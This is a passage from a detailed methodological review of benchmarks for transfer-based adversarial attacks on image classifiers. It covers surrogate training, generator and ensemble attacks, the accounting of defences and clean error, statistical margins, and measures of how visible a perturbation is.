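With β = 15, the gradient at z = −0.1 is 0.18 instead of zero. IAA also rescales F in each layer. Its inventors chose these numbers with Bayesian optimisation, an automated search, to align the attack's direction with the distribution of real images. Zhao and colleagues think optimising the parameters for transfer is the main reason for IAA's success. If so, comparing IAA with SGM at a fixed γ of 0.5 is partly comparing a tuned attack with an untuned one. A search over γ with the same number of trials would be a fairer test of SGM.

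DSM (Dark Surrogate Model) trains a new surrogate from scratch, using soft labels from an existing network, such as 80% dog and 15% wolf. The training images include mixtures of several photographs. RFA (Robust Feature-guided Attack) uses an adversarially trained surrogate, meaning one trained on adversarial images so that it resists them.

| Attack | Extra work before the attack | Average on four victims, TransferAttackEval | Inception-v3, TransferAttackEval | Inception-v3, TransferAttack |
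|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | none | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.9% |
| LinBP | none | 79.6% | 82.8% | 47.5% |
| IAA | parameter search | 83.2% | 83.9% | 55.2% |
| DSM | training with a teacher | 67.8% | 57.3% | 74.9% |
| RFA, weak training | adversarial training | 87.0% | 89.2% | – |
| RFA, strong training | adversarial training | 75.2% | 81.1% | – |

RFA's success depends heavily on the strength of the adversarial training. On DenseNet-121, the weakly trained version succeeds on 99.1% of images and the strongly trained version on 77.7%, slightly below plain PGD. On the vision transformer, the strongly trained version does better, at 73.3% against 63.1%. Zhao and colleagues write that IAA achieves the best results in this category, but weakly trained RFA has a higher average in their main table. IAA does better on the two easiest victims and RFA on the other two.

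SGM's place in the ranking is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report 79.1% for it on DenseNet-121 in one table and 90.3% in another, without explaining the difference. Plain PGD scores 79.6%, so SGM improves on it only if the higher figure is right. That figure seems more plausible to me because SGM leads PGD by 69.8% to 53.9% at half the perturbation limit, and I would not expect that lead to vanish at the full limit, where neither attack is near 100%.

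DSM is the only attack in the table that does better on Inception-v3 in TransferAttack than in the other benchmark, and the only one of the four tested in both that replaces the ordinary ResNet-50 weights with its own. This suggests that the ordinary weights in TransferAttack make a poor surrogate. The momentum in TransferAttack's backbone could explain DSM's improvement, but it should have helped SGM, LinBP and IAA as well. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two teams may have used different copies of DSM's network. IAA may have a further problem if its parameters came from a search on one set of weights, because they might not suit another.

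### A surrogate with 34.9% accuracy

Zhao and colleagues also measured each modified surrogate's accuracy on images that the original ResNet-50 labelled correctly. IAA's surrogate labelled only 34.9% of them correctly, yet the adversarial images made with it fooled DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time.

The attacker needs the surrogate for its gradients, and a network can have useful gradients even if its labels are often wrong. When the surrogate mislabels the original photograph, the attack still lowers the score of the true label, and it may do so by damaging features that the victim relies on.

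Zhao and colleagues report a "clear negative correlation" between transfer and the surrogate's other properties. Their table supports this only weakly. Across the six surrogates, including the unmodified one, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is about −0.4, which is easy to get by chance with six points. DSM also goes against the trend, since it does better than the original network on transfer and on both of their interpretability measures.

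SGM and LinBP have the same accuracy and interpretability as the original to the printed decimal place. Zhao and colleagues say that they applied both modifications to the forward pass and that the effects were tiny. That is surprising, because halving F in every block should change a network's features considerably. One would expect identical values if the forward pass had stayed the same, so this part of the experiment is worth rechecking. This doubt doesn't affect the finding about IAA, which shows that a surrogate's accuracy can be a very poor guide to how well its adversarial images transfer.

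### Training a generator

A generator attack moves most of the work to before the attacker sees the image. Once the attacker has trained the generator, G, against a fixed classifier, each new image needs only one forward pass:

x′ = Clip( G(x), ε )

Clip keeps the change within the perturbation limit. The attacks differ mainly in how they train G. GAP uses ordinary cross-entropy, and CDA uses a relativistic version that compares the classifier's outputs for the altered and original images. GAPF and BIA instead train G to push the two images' features apart. BIA first pools the channels of the feature map, which discards some detail. During training, it also randomly varies how the classifier's input images are normalised, to imitate other datasets.

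A generator can be trained with a different perturbation limit from the one used in the attack. Zhao and colleagues trained GAP with limits from 4 to 32, tested each generator at 16, and found that the transfer success rate varied by about 25 points. Training limits between 8 and 16 gave the best results whatever the attack limit, so the customary training limit of 10 is reasonable. They had expected matching limits to work best and have no explanation for this result.

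Clipping could explain some of the mismatch. Suppose the generator raises one pixel by 12 and another by 30. A training limit of 10 reduces both changes to 10, but a limit of 16 in the attack leaves them at 12 and 16, a pattern that did not occur in training. During training, clipping also blocks the gradient at both pixels, so the generator cannot learn to correct their relative sizes. But if the training limit is very loose, the generator can learn to depend on large changes that the attack later clips. Zhao and colleagues tested this setting only for GAP, and the other generators may react differently.

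At the usual limit of 16, CDA averages 94.6% on the four victims, GAPF 92.7%, TTP 86.9%, BIA 83.4% and GAP 67.4%. CDA's lead contradicts Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that feature-based losses beat output-based ones, since CDA uses an output loss. At a limit of 8, however, GAPF and BIA do beat CDA. Zhao and colleagues also describe TTP as far behind BIA, although it beats BIA at 16.

These scores may partly reflect the classifier that the generators trained against. Zhao and colleagues name ResNet-50 as the surrogate for their main table, but their list of settings gives ResNet-152 for GAP, CDA, GAPF and BIA. Among the generators, only TTP used ResNet-50. The iterative attacks therefore used a different surrogate from most of the generators, and nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if DI or FIA also used ResNet-152.

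Training data are another resource that benchmarks can leave unreported. Wang and colleagues say that CDA (which they call CDTP) can train on paintings or cartoons and then attack ordinary photographs. In their benchmark, CDA averages 69.6%, behind LTP at 75.1%. LTP appears to be the same attack as GAPF, which finished behind CDA in TransferAttackEval. The gap changes most on the vision transformer, where CDA leads by about 10 points in TransferAttackEval but trails by 15 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Different training images or a different classifier could cause this reversal, but Wang and colleagues' table doesn't list which images or classifier they used.

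Some newer generators use more than one trained network. DSVA uses features from two vision transformers that learned without labels, and DiffAttack needs a diffusion model, a large network trained to create pictures. Among targeted generators, M3D trains against two classifiers and averages 46.8%, compared with 29.9% for TTP. Some of that difference could come from the second classifier. TTP also needs a separate generator for each target class, so covering all the ImageNet classes would take 1,000 of them.

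### Attacking several surrogates together

An ensemble attack computes its gradient from several surrogates, in the hope that a change which fools all of them will also fool a new one. The simplest version averages their losses:

L(x′) = (1/K) · Σ L( f_k(x′), y )

K is the number of networks. The attacker can also average the networks' raw scores (logits) or their probabilities, and this choice changes which networks influence the attack most. Suppose one network gives the true label a probability of 0.9, while another is already fooled and gives it 0.001. The gradient with respect to the true label's logit is about ten times larger for the fooled network when the attacker averages losses, but about ninety times larger for the network that is not fooled when the attacker averages probabilities. Much of the later research is about finding better weights than either rule provides.

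Wang and colleagues attack ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together and conclude that equal weights are "suboptimal". They name four methods that adapt the weights or adjust the gradients and say that these outperform plain averaging. Their table doesn't support this. The right-hand column leaves out the four surrogates:

| Attack | Average, all 13 networks | Average, 9 unseen networks |
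|---|---|---|
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| Plain averaging | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 51.7% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 43.2% |

Only AdaEA scores higher than plain averaging, by less than half a point, and its lead comes almost entirely from two defences. It does slightly worse than plain averaging on three of the four vision transformers. CWA, which aims for flat regions of the loss that all the networks share, scores much lower, but it might need more than ten iterations. SVRE also scores lower than plain averaging, and it uses more computation because it takes additional steps within each iteration.

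SVRE does a little better on targeted attacks. After 300 iterations, it makes the nine unseen networks predict the chosen label for 3.9% of images on average, compared with 0.3% for plain averaging. AdaEA almost never succeeds on these networks and often fails even on its own surrogates.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) introduces NAMEA, another way to combine networks. It separates the gradients in image areas that the networks attend to from those in other areas, then merges them by meta-learning. The paper reports average gains on ImageNet of 15.0% over AdaEA and 9.6% over SMER. By those figures, SMER beat AdaEA by about five points, but AdaEA is ahead in TransferAttack, so the order of the two baselines depends on the setup. If AdaEA is no better than plain averaging, NAMEA might also beat plain averaging by a wide margin. A direct test would need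 to give both methods the same number of gradients, since meta-learning usually requires extra ones.

MBA has the highest score in Wang and colleagues' ensemble table, at 74.1%. It fine-tunes one network and samples many variants of it. According to the caption, every attack used all four surrogates, but this seems doubtful for MBA and two similar attacks, Ghost Networks and LGV. Ghost Networks fooled Inception-v3 on only 51.6% of images, which is implausibly low if Inception-v3 was one of its surrogates. If MBA also started from a single network, its lead over the four-network attacks is more impressive than it looks in the table, although MBA needed extra training.

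### Four surrogates against one

The plain ensemble of four networks averages 52.2% on the nine unseen networks, while MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone averages 27.7%. The ensemble computes four gradients per iteration instead of one, or 40 per image instead of 10. It also uses information from three more architectures, which no number of gradients from ResNet-50 can fully replace. Running MI-FGSM with four noisy copies per iteration would show how much the extra gradients contribute, and the remaining gap would be a reasonable estimate of what the extra networks add.

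The average over all 13 networks widens the gap because four of them are the ensemble's own surrogates. Near-perfect success on four surrogates adds about 31 points to the average, while one surrogate adds about 8. Including surrogates in the average also puts attacks that train their own surrogate at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues list average success rates of 47.0% for MTA, which trains a special surrogate for transfer, and 48.1% for IAA. IAA fools ResNet-50 every time because ResNet-50 is its surrogate, while MTA, which uses a different surrogate, fools it 68.7% of the time. Without ResNet-50, MTA leads by 45.2% to 43.7%.

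Using more networks doesn't always make an attack stronger. BSR, the input-transformation attack that shuffles and rotates image blocks, uses only ResNet-50 and averages 64.4% on the same nine networks, 12 points above the plain ensemble. But it uses 200 gradients per image, five times as many as the ensemble. A useful experiment would give an ensemble 200 gradients too, perhaps by running BSR with five transformed copies of the image on each of four networks.

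### Declaring data, training and models

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that attacks which design new surrogates or generators need more computation and data. They say that such attacks outperform those using off-the-shelf networks "in almost all cases", but FIA, with an ordinary ResNet-50, averages 86.2%, more than IAA, DSM, GAP and BIA. Extra training therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer, and readers need to know which attacks had it.

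A paper could report costs according to when the attacker pays them:

| Attack | Once, before any attack | For each image | Trained networks involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | nothing | one gradient per iteration | one surrogate |
| FIA | nothing | 30 gradients, then one partial gradient per iteration | one surrogate |
| IAA | parameter search | one gradient per iteration | one surrogate |
| DSM | full training of a surrogate | one gradient per iteration | surrogate and teacher |
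| RFA | adversarial training | one gradient per iteration | one surrogate |
| CDA | training of a generator | one forward pass | classifier and generator |
| Plain ensemble of four | nothing | four gradients per iteration | four surrogates |

Costs in the second column matter less the more images the attacker has:

cost per image = training cost / number of images + cost of each attack

Training a new surrogate with 90 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, a common schedule, takes about 115 million gradients. Spread over a benchmark of 5,000 images, that is 23,000 gradients per image, far more than even the most compute-intensive input-transformation attacks use. Spread over a million images, it is only 115. If the attack itself takes 50 gradients per image, training and using the new surrogate takes fewer gradients in total than an attack with 1,000 gradients per image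 after about 120,000 images. Papers should therefore report the training compute separately instead of dividing it by the size of their test set.

Training could arguably be left out of the comparison altogether. An ordinary ResNet-50 also took a great deal of computation to train, but nobody counts that towards MI-FGSM because the weights are free to download. The same applies to DSM's surrogate once someone publishes it. Leaving training out seems right for estimating risk to a victim, since later attackers don't have to repeat it, but is less convincing for judging whether an idea is efficient. Reporting both the computation used for training and whether the weights are public would let readers decide whether to count it.

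An attack that trains on extra data requires access to that data as well as the compute for training. Retraining a surrogate on ImageNet requires access to ImageNet, while training a generator on cartoons does not. A useful declaration would give the number of images, their source, whether they had labels and whether the victim was trained on the same set.

The list of models should include every network that influenced the attack, even if it isn't used to compute the final perturbation. For example, MA (Model Alignment) fine-tunes its surrogate to agree with a separately trained "witness" network. If the witness has the same architecture as one of the victims, success on that victim is weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar architectures. The same applies to any network used to choose a layer or search for parameters.

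Researchers can equalise many of these resources directly. A surrogate from DSM or RFA is another network, so DI and FIA can run on it too, and an iterative attack can use the ResNet-152 that a generator trained against. Where this is impractical, it seems better to rank attacks in separate groups, such as one public surrogate, several public surrogates and additional training, than to apply a correction, because a fourth architecture or a million extra photographs can't be converted into an equivalent number of gradient evaluations.

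## Test images, victim models and defences

An attack's score depends heavily on the test images and victim models, even when the surrogate, training data and number of gradients are held fixed. In TransferAttackEval, plain PGD with ResNet-50 as the surrogate succeeds on 79.6% of images against DenseNet-121 and on 22.1% against AT, a network trained on adversarial images. But AT mislabels 22.2% of the same images when they are unaltered, so the 22.1% is not evidence that the attack worked.

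### Clean error

Zhao and colleagues list each victim's accuracy on unaltered images. The clean error, which is the share of these images a victim mislabels, is 0% for the three undefended convolutional networks, 5.3% for the vision transformer and between 2.0% and 23.0% for the defences they ran themselves. The convolutional networks make no errors because Zhao and colleagues kept only photographs that ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and Inception-v3 all label correctly. They did not require the transformer or the defences to label the photographs correctly.

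If c is the clean error, the success rate is

s = (1 − c) · b + c · (1 − r)

where b is the share of correctly labelled images that the attack breaks, and r is the share of mislabelled images that it accidentally repairs. If there are no repairs, b = (s − c)/(1 − c). The strongly trained version of RFA scores 62.0% on AT, so it breaks about 51% of the images that AT would have labelled correctly. CDA's 26.0% shrinks to about 5%. For PGD the formula gives slightly less than zero, which is impossible, so PGD must have repaired some images. If it repaired 5% of AT's errors, it broke only 1.3% of the correct labels.

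Clean error can also distort comparisons between defences. PGD scores 18.6% on FD, a second adversarially trained network, which is 3.5 points lower than its score on AT. This gap reflects the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs and doesn't show that FD is safer. FD's clean error is also 18.6%, and PGD causes almost no additional errors on either network.

### Filtering the images

The usual remedy is to test only on photographs that every victim labels correctly. TA-Bench does this for its ten main networks, and Zhao and colleagues could extend their filter to the defences. Their three adversarially trained networks alone would remove at least 23% of the 5,000 photographs if they all mislabel the same ones, and almost 64% if no two networks mislabel the same photograph. That would leave between about 1,800 and 3,850 photographs, which is still plenty.

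Photographs that every network classifies correctly are probably easier than average, so an attack may succeed less often on them than on a random selection. The filtered set also changes whenever someone adds a victim model, which makes old and new scores harder to compare. Some defences apply random processing to each image and may classify the same photograph correctly only some of the time. It therefore seems sensible to publish the clean error even after filtering.

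*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) instead counts an attack as successful if it changes the victim's label, even if the original label was wrong. An image that the victim already mislabels therefore counts as a success only if the attack changes its label. The drawback is that changing a wrong label to the right one also counts as a success.

By this measure, transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates rarely succeed against adversarially trained networks. With a perturbation limit of 4, MI-FGSM changes the label of 1.3% to 1.7% of images on three such ResNets. LGV, which attacks a series of retrained surrogates, changes 2.3% to 2.9%. These tests use a quarter of TransferAttackEval's perturbation limit, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they support the view that most of the 22% on AT is clean error.

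TransferAttack doesn't report clean error rates, so readers have to estimate them. The weakest attacks in its gradient table all score about 40% on its adversarially trained victim and 26% on RS, a defence based on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If these figures are close to the clean error rates, about five points of every attack's average come from images that these two victims misclassify without any attack.

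### Averaging over victims

Including the surrogate, ResNet-50, among the victims raises I-FGSM's average in TransferAttack even more, from 21.7% to 27.7%. ResNet-50 contributes 7.7 of the 27.7 points, the two victims with high apparent clean errors contribute 5.1, and the other ten networks contribute only about 15.

Removing the surrogate does not settle how much each kind of victim should count. PI-FGSM (the patch-wise attack) and GI-FGSM (which builds up momentum with large early steps) have the same average in Wang and colleagues' table, but very different strengths:

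| Victims | PI-FGSM | GI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, the surrogate | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Three other convolutional networks | 64.0% | 62.4% |
| Four vision transformers | 19.8% | 30.6% |
| Five defences | 42.2% | 34.5% |
| All 13 networks | 44.7% | 44.7% |

Removing one transformer, Swin, would put PI-FGSM ahead by 1.2 points, while removing DiffPure instead would put GI-FGSM ahead by almost two points. Neither attack is better in general, so a single ranking of the two mostly reflects how many transformers and defences the experimenters included. Separate averages for each group would be more useful, with the surrogate in its own column.

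### Adversarial training, purification and PubDef

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks a network during training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly:

minimise over the network's weights the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel

AT and FD were both trained on perturbations of up to 8 levels per pixel value. FD also has extra layers that remove noise from the network's features. A third network, AT2, was trained on perturbations with an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of at most 3.0, presumably with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 16/255 gives an L2 norm of about 24, eight times AT2's limit. The same change is 16 levels per pixel value, only twice the limit for AT and FD. This may explain why PGD scores 61.2% on AT2, although AT2's clean error is 23.0%.

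A purifier tries to remove the perturbation from an image before classification, without changing the classifier. NRP is a network trained to remove perturbations produced by attacks on a classifier's features. DiffPure adds noise that should mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both.

PubDef trains a classifier on adversarial images made with 24 publicly available networks, assuming that a transfer attacker will probably use a public network too. Zhao and colleagues tested PubDef at a perturbation limit of 16, whereas its inventors used 4, so high attack success rates in their tests do not contradict the original results.

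| Attack | NRP | DiffPure | AT | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean error) | 9.8% | 8.3% | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| PGD | 78.9% | 13.1% | 22.1% | 48.7% |
| MI | 49.4% | 21.4% | 22.6% | 60.8% |
| PI (look-ahead) | 93.3% | 20.4% | 22.8% | 73.1% |
| FIA | 71.6% | 28.5% | 25.1% | 92.6% |
| RFA, strong training | 21.0% | 69.4% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| CDA | 3.9% | 62.0% | 26.0% | 98.1% |
| GAPF | 14.3% | 28.9% | 23.4% | 99.3% |

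The ranking of attacks changes from one defence to another. Look-ahead PI is the strongest attack against NRP, RFA is the strongest against DiffPure and AT, and GAPF is the strongest against PubDef. CDA succeeds on 62.0% of images against DiffPure but only 3.9% against NRP.

CDA's score against NRP is lower than NRP's clean error. At least 60% of the photographs that the classifier mislabels because of NRP must therefore get the right label when CDA alters them first. NRP was trained on adversarial images, so it may damage ordinary photographs by processing them as if they contained perturbations. It may do less damage when an image does contain a large perturbation of a familiar kind.

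Zhao and colleagues attribute DiffPure's weakness against smooth, coarse patterns to its use of fine-grained noise. They say NRP has the opposite weakness because it learned from smooth patterns like those that generators produce. This explains the results for CDA and PGD well, but it is less convincing for MI and look-ahead PI. These two momentum attacks differ only in where they compute the gradient, yet their success rates against NRP are 49.4% and 93.3%. FIA's 71.6% success rate is also hard to explain, because NRP's training images came from attacks that, like FIA, target features.

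TransferAttack's results raise further doubts. CDA scores 70.8% against NRP and 32.5% against DiffPure in TransferAttack, but scores higher against DiffPure than NRP in TransferAttackEval. LTP, which seems to be the same attack as GAPF, has similar scores against DiffPure in both benchmarks (26.0% and 28.9%), but against NRP it scores 69.8% in TransferAttack and 14.3% in TransferAttackEval. At least for LTP, differences in how the two teams set up NRP seem more likely to explain the gap than a general difference in the attack's strength.

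### The classifier behind the defence

A purifier needs a classifier to label the cleaned image, and that choice could explain some of these differences. Zhao and colleagues list WideResNet-50-2 for DiffPure but name no classifier for NRP. If NRP's classifier was ResNet-50, the surrogate, the attacker had a large advantage against NRP that it lacked against DiffPure. This would help to explain why PGD scores 78.9% against NRP and 13.1% against DiffPure. It would not explain why CDA scores higher against DiffPure than against NRP.

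The same problem probably affects three simpler defences in TransferAttackEval. One reduces the number of colour levels, one replaces random pixels with their neighbours, and one resizes and pads the image. PGD succeeds on 100%, 100% and 98.2% of images against them, respectively, but on only 79.6% against undefended DenseNet-121. Scores this high suggest that the defences were protecting ResNet-50, the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such processing is generally not useful. If the protected classifier was the surrogate, their results show only that the processing fails to stop an attacker who has the protected network's weights, which a transfer attacker lacks.

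A fair comparison would put every purifier in front of the same classifier, one the attacker has not used, and also report that classifier's score without a purifier. The difference between the two scores would show the purifier's effect.

A defence's ranking against attackers with full access to the network does not reliably predict its ranking against transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. It ranks second among defended ImageNet models against AutoAttack, a standard set of full-access attacks, but does worse than much simpler adversarially trained ResNets against several transfer attacks. They suspect that attackers exploit the ordinary network because it resembles their surrogates.

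### Attacking from a defended surrogate

Most of the attacks covered so far use an undefended surrogate, even when the victim has a defence. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested whether this makes attacks look weaker than they are. The researchers ran nine attacks on 181 models and did not use the surrogates as victims. The models classified images from ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4, or from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a limit of 8.

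Their results for VNI-FGSM, which combines NI with variance tuning, show the pattern. The figures are the victims' average error, including clean error:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended victims | CIFAR-10, defended victims | ImageNet, undefended victims | ImageNet, defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Undefended | 85.6% | 15.7% | 58.2% | 30.0% |
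| Defended | 29.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 36.4% |

An attacker does best by matching the victim. A defended surrogate works better against defended victims and much worse against ordinary ones.

Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game in which the attacker picks an attack and a surrogate, and the defender picks a defended or undefended model. On CIFAR-10, both sides do best with a defended model. The victim's error is then 29.47%, compared with 16.89% if the attacker can use only undefended surrogates. Subtracting the clean error of 12.28% leaves expected losses of 17.19 and 4.61 points, so allowing defended surrogates makes the loss 3.73 times as large. On ImageNet, it raises the loss from 3.67 to 7.89 points, a factor of 2.15.

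These ratios depend heavily on subtracting the clean error. Without the subtraction, the victim's error grows by a factor of only 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 1.13 on ImageNet. The subtraction is right because the attacker did not cause the clean errors. But a large ratio can still describe a small change, as on ImageNet, where the attacker fools about four more images in a hundred.

Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of WideResNet-101-2, a shared architecture that helps to isolate the effect of the defence. On average across their attacks, some of which also query the victim, the defended surrogates raised the success rate against defended victims by 6.42 points and lowered it against an undefended ResNet-50 by 35.19 points. The gain can be large in relative terms, as when the success rate of Ghost Networks against Swin-L, a strongly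 defended transformer, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%.

LGV benefits less. It retrains its surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, and both teams suspect that this removes much of a defended surrogate's robustness.

Fenaux and colleagues overstate when they write that existing work tests attacks exclusively from undefended surrogates. TransferAttackEval includes RFA, whose surrogate is adversarially trained, and RFA's success against AT is consistent with their finding. But RFA is only one of the 23 attacks in that table, which doesn't show how DI or FIA would do against AT from the same surrogate. This gap matters because an attacker can download a defended network as easily as an undefended one.

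They also report that the surrogate's own robustness matters little once it has a defence. The evidence is rather thin, because they compared only ten surrogates. The correlations were between −0.5 and 0.5 across the attacks, and with so few points even a correlation of 0.5 could arise by chance, or a real effect could go undetected.

### Network weights and saved images

The newer ResNet weights that Wang and colleagues recommend were trained with stronger data augmentation. Researchers can select them in the torchvision library with the setting "DEFAULT". This setting loads the best weights in the installed version of the library, which can change between versions, so papers should name the exact weights they use.

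Newer weights should usually make a victim harder to fool. Their effect on a surrogate is less predictable, as RFA's mixed results with adversarial training suggest. TransferAttack uses ResNet-50 mainly as a surrogate, so the recommendation could change the gradients that most attacks use while leaving most victims unchanged. Wang and colleagues do not measure either effect. Testing the old and new weights in both roles would take four combinations and show how much of a score comes from each role.

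Image size can also affect results. Wang and colleagues resize all photographs to 224 × 224 pixels. Zhao and colleagues use 299 × 299 for Inception-v3 and 224 × 224 for their other networks, but do not explain how they match the sizes when they test images made with ResNet-50 on Inception-v3. Enlarging the images after the attack would smooth the perturbation, while attacking ResNet-50 at 299 × 299 would avoid this. Either choice could contribute to the large difference between the two benchmarks' results on Inception-v3.

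The effect of saving an image as an 8-bit file depends on the step size and the file format. Zhao and colleagues write that the sign function keeps images in 8-bit form, but this is true only if the step is a whole number, as in TA-Bench. With TransferAttack's step of 1.6, ten full steps change a pixel by 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 in either direction, unless it reaches black or white. Rounding to the nearest whole number then moves the pixel by at most 0.4, which is small compared with the limit of 16. Software that drops the decimals can move it by up to 0.8, always towards black.

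PNG files keep the rounded values exactly. JPG files discard fine detail and can change a pixel by several levels, enough to weaken the attack or push the image past the perturbation limit. Wang and colleagues recommend either format, but PNG seems better for comparing attacks, with JPG as a separate test of whether the perturbation survives compression.

### How many images are enough

Even with fixed victims and files, a different random selection of photographs would give a slightly different score. If p is the success rate and N the number of images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

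1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/N )

| Test images | Margin at 50% success | Margin at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±0.8 points |

These margins apply to one attack's score. When two attacks alter the same photographs, a paired test gives a better estimate of the difference because it uses only the images on which their results differ. Suppose attack A fools the victim on 520 of 1,000 images and attack B on 500. If A alone succeeds on 40 images and B alone on 20, the two-point lead has a margin of about 1.5 points and is probably real. With 160 and 140 instead, the lead is the same but the margin is 3.4 points, so chance could easily explain it.

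The totals are identical in both cases, so a table of success rates is not enough for a paired test. Researchers would have to publish the result for each image, which takes very little space. They should also allow for the number of comparisons. Testing every pair among 23 attacks means 253 comparisons, and about 13 would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if all the attacks were equally good.

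In the repeated runs by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, most attacks gave identical results each time, so the photographs must have stayed the same. The standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.013 for the other attacks therefore reflect only the attacks' own randomness. Even a score with a deviation of zero could move by about three points on a new set of 1,000 photographs.

Adding photographs also doesn't make up for having few victims. On the four undefended victims in TransferAttackEval, VT beats TI by 4.1 and 1.4 points on two and trails it by 1.5 and 3.6 points on the others. However many photographs were used, the average of these four differences would be weak evidence about which attack is better on a fifth network.

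### The Google Cloud Vision test

Zhao and colleagues could afford to test only 100 images per attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. The attacker does not know the service's architecture or training data, so testing on it is closer to a real attack than testing on another ImageNet network. Zhao and colleagues say they selected the images randomly for each attack. If the selections differed, a paired test is impossible, and the margin of error for the difference between two attacks' success rates is about 13 to 14 percentage points at typical rates.

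Most of the ranking is therefore too uncertain to use. Seventeen of the 25 results, including those for plain PGD and for gradient and input-augmentation attacks, lie between 55% and 68%, and even the two ends of that range are not clearly different. The generators score higher, with GAPF at 94%, BIA at 88%, CDA at 86% and GAP at 80%, compared with 55% for PGD. Sampling error cannot explain gaps that large, but the order among BIA, CDA and GAP remains uncertain.

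Success is also hard to define on such a service, because its labels differ from ImageNet's. Zhao and colleagues count any change in the top label as a success, which makes the clean error zero by definition. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shows why this can be misleading, using a photograph of a baseball that Amazon's service labelled "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. A tiny perturbation that swapped the first two labels would count as a success, although both are correct and "Baseball" might still be on the list.

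Zhao and colleagues' table has no row for harmless changes, such as random noise of the same size. If noise changed the top label on 40% of images, PGD's 55% would be much less impressive. This control would need only 100 more images. A stricter test would check whether any correct label remains, but someone would have to decide which of the service's labels are correct for each photograph.

Mao and colleagues adapted their measures to these problems and tested four commercial services, including Google's. For each task, they used 200 photographs and 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack, which produced 36,000 adversarial images. That many images make it easier to compare the combinations, but each combination was tested on only 200 photographs, so a measured success rate of 50% could differ from the rate on new photographs by about seven percentage points either way. On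 average, the attacks did poorly, and single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. Most of the attacks were early ones, however, so the study does not show how DI or a modern generator would have done under the same measures.

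## Equal perturbation limits and unequal visibility

Most of the comparisons so far gave every attack the same perturbation limit, usually 16. The limit caps the change to each pixel value, but one attack may change every value by the full amount while another does so for only some. Two attacks with the same limit can therefore change an image by very different total amounts, and a person may notice one much more easily than the other.

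The mean squared error (MSE) measures the total change, as the average of the squared changes over all pixel values. Papers usually convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / MSE )

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and halving every change adds about 6 decibels. Three invented attacks show how PSNR and the limit can disagree:

| What the attack does | Largest change | MSE | PSNR |
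|---|---|---|---|
| Moves every pixel value by 16 | 16 | 256 | 24.0 |
| Moves a quarter of the values by 16 and leaves the rest alone | 16 | 64 | 30.1 |
| Moves every pixel value by 8 | 8 | 64 | 30.1 |

The first two attacks have the same perturbation limit, although the first has four times the MSE of the second. The last two attacks have the same PSNR. A PSNR of 24.0 is the lowest possible at a limit of 16, because an attack can at most change every value by 16.

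PSNR ignores where the changes are. Noise in a clear sky is easier to see than the same noise on gravel, but both count equally. Zhao and colleagues therefore add four other measures:

- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in two images, and equals 1 if they are identical.
- Colour difference (ΔE) averages a standard formula, designed to match human colour perception, over all pixels.
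- LPIPS compares the features that a neural network, here AlexNet, computes from the two images. Lower values mean more similar images.
- FID compares the whole set of altered images with the set of originals, using features from Inception-v3. Lower is again better.

### Visibility at a limit of 16

The success rates below are averages over the four undefended victims in TransferAttackEval.

| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | ΔE | LPIPS | FID | Average success |
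|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 33.8 | 54.3% |
| DI | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66.1 | 76.2% |
| MI | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 47.6 | 62.8% |
| RFA, strong training | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60.3 | 75.2% |
| CDA | 24.2 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 | 94.6% |

In pixel values, PGD and DI typically change each value by about 10 levels, MI by 14.6 and CDA by 15.7. CDA therefore changes almost the whole image by the maximum allowed, while PGD stays well below it.

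The ΔE values are useful only for comparing attacks with each other. Brightening a mid-grey pixel by 10 levels gives a ΔE of nearly 4 on the standard scale, so PGD's average of 0.66 must be on some other scale.

The measures of visibility can also contradict each other. The strongly trained version of RFA has the second-worst PSNR of the 25 rows in the full table but the best SSIM, so it is one of the most visible attacks by PSNR and one of the least visible by SSIM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its smooth perturbations leave the structure of the image largely intact.

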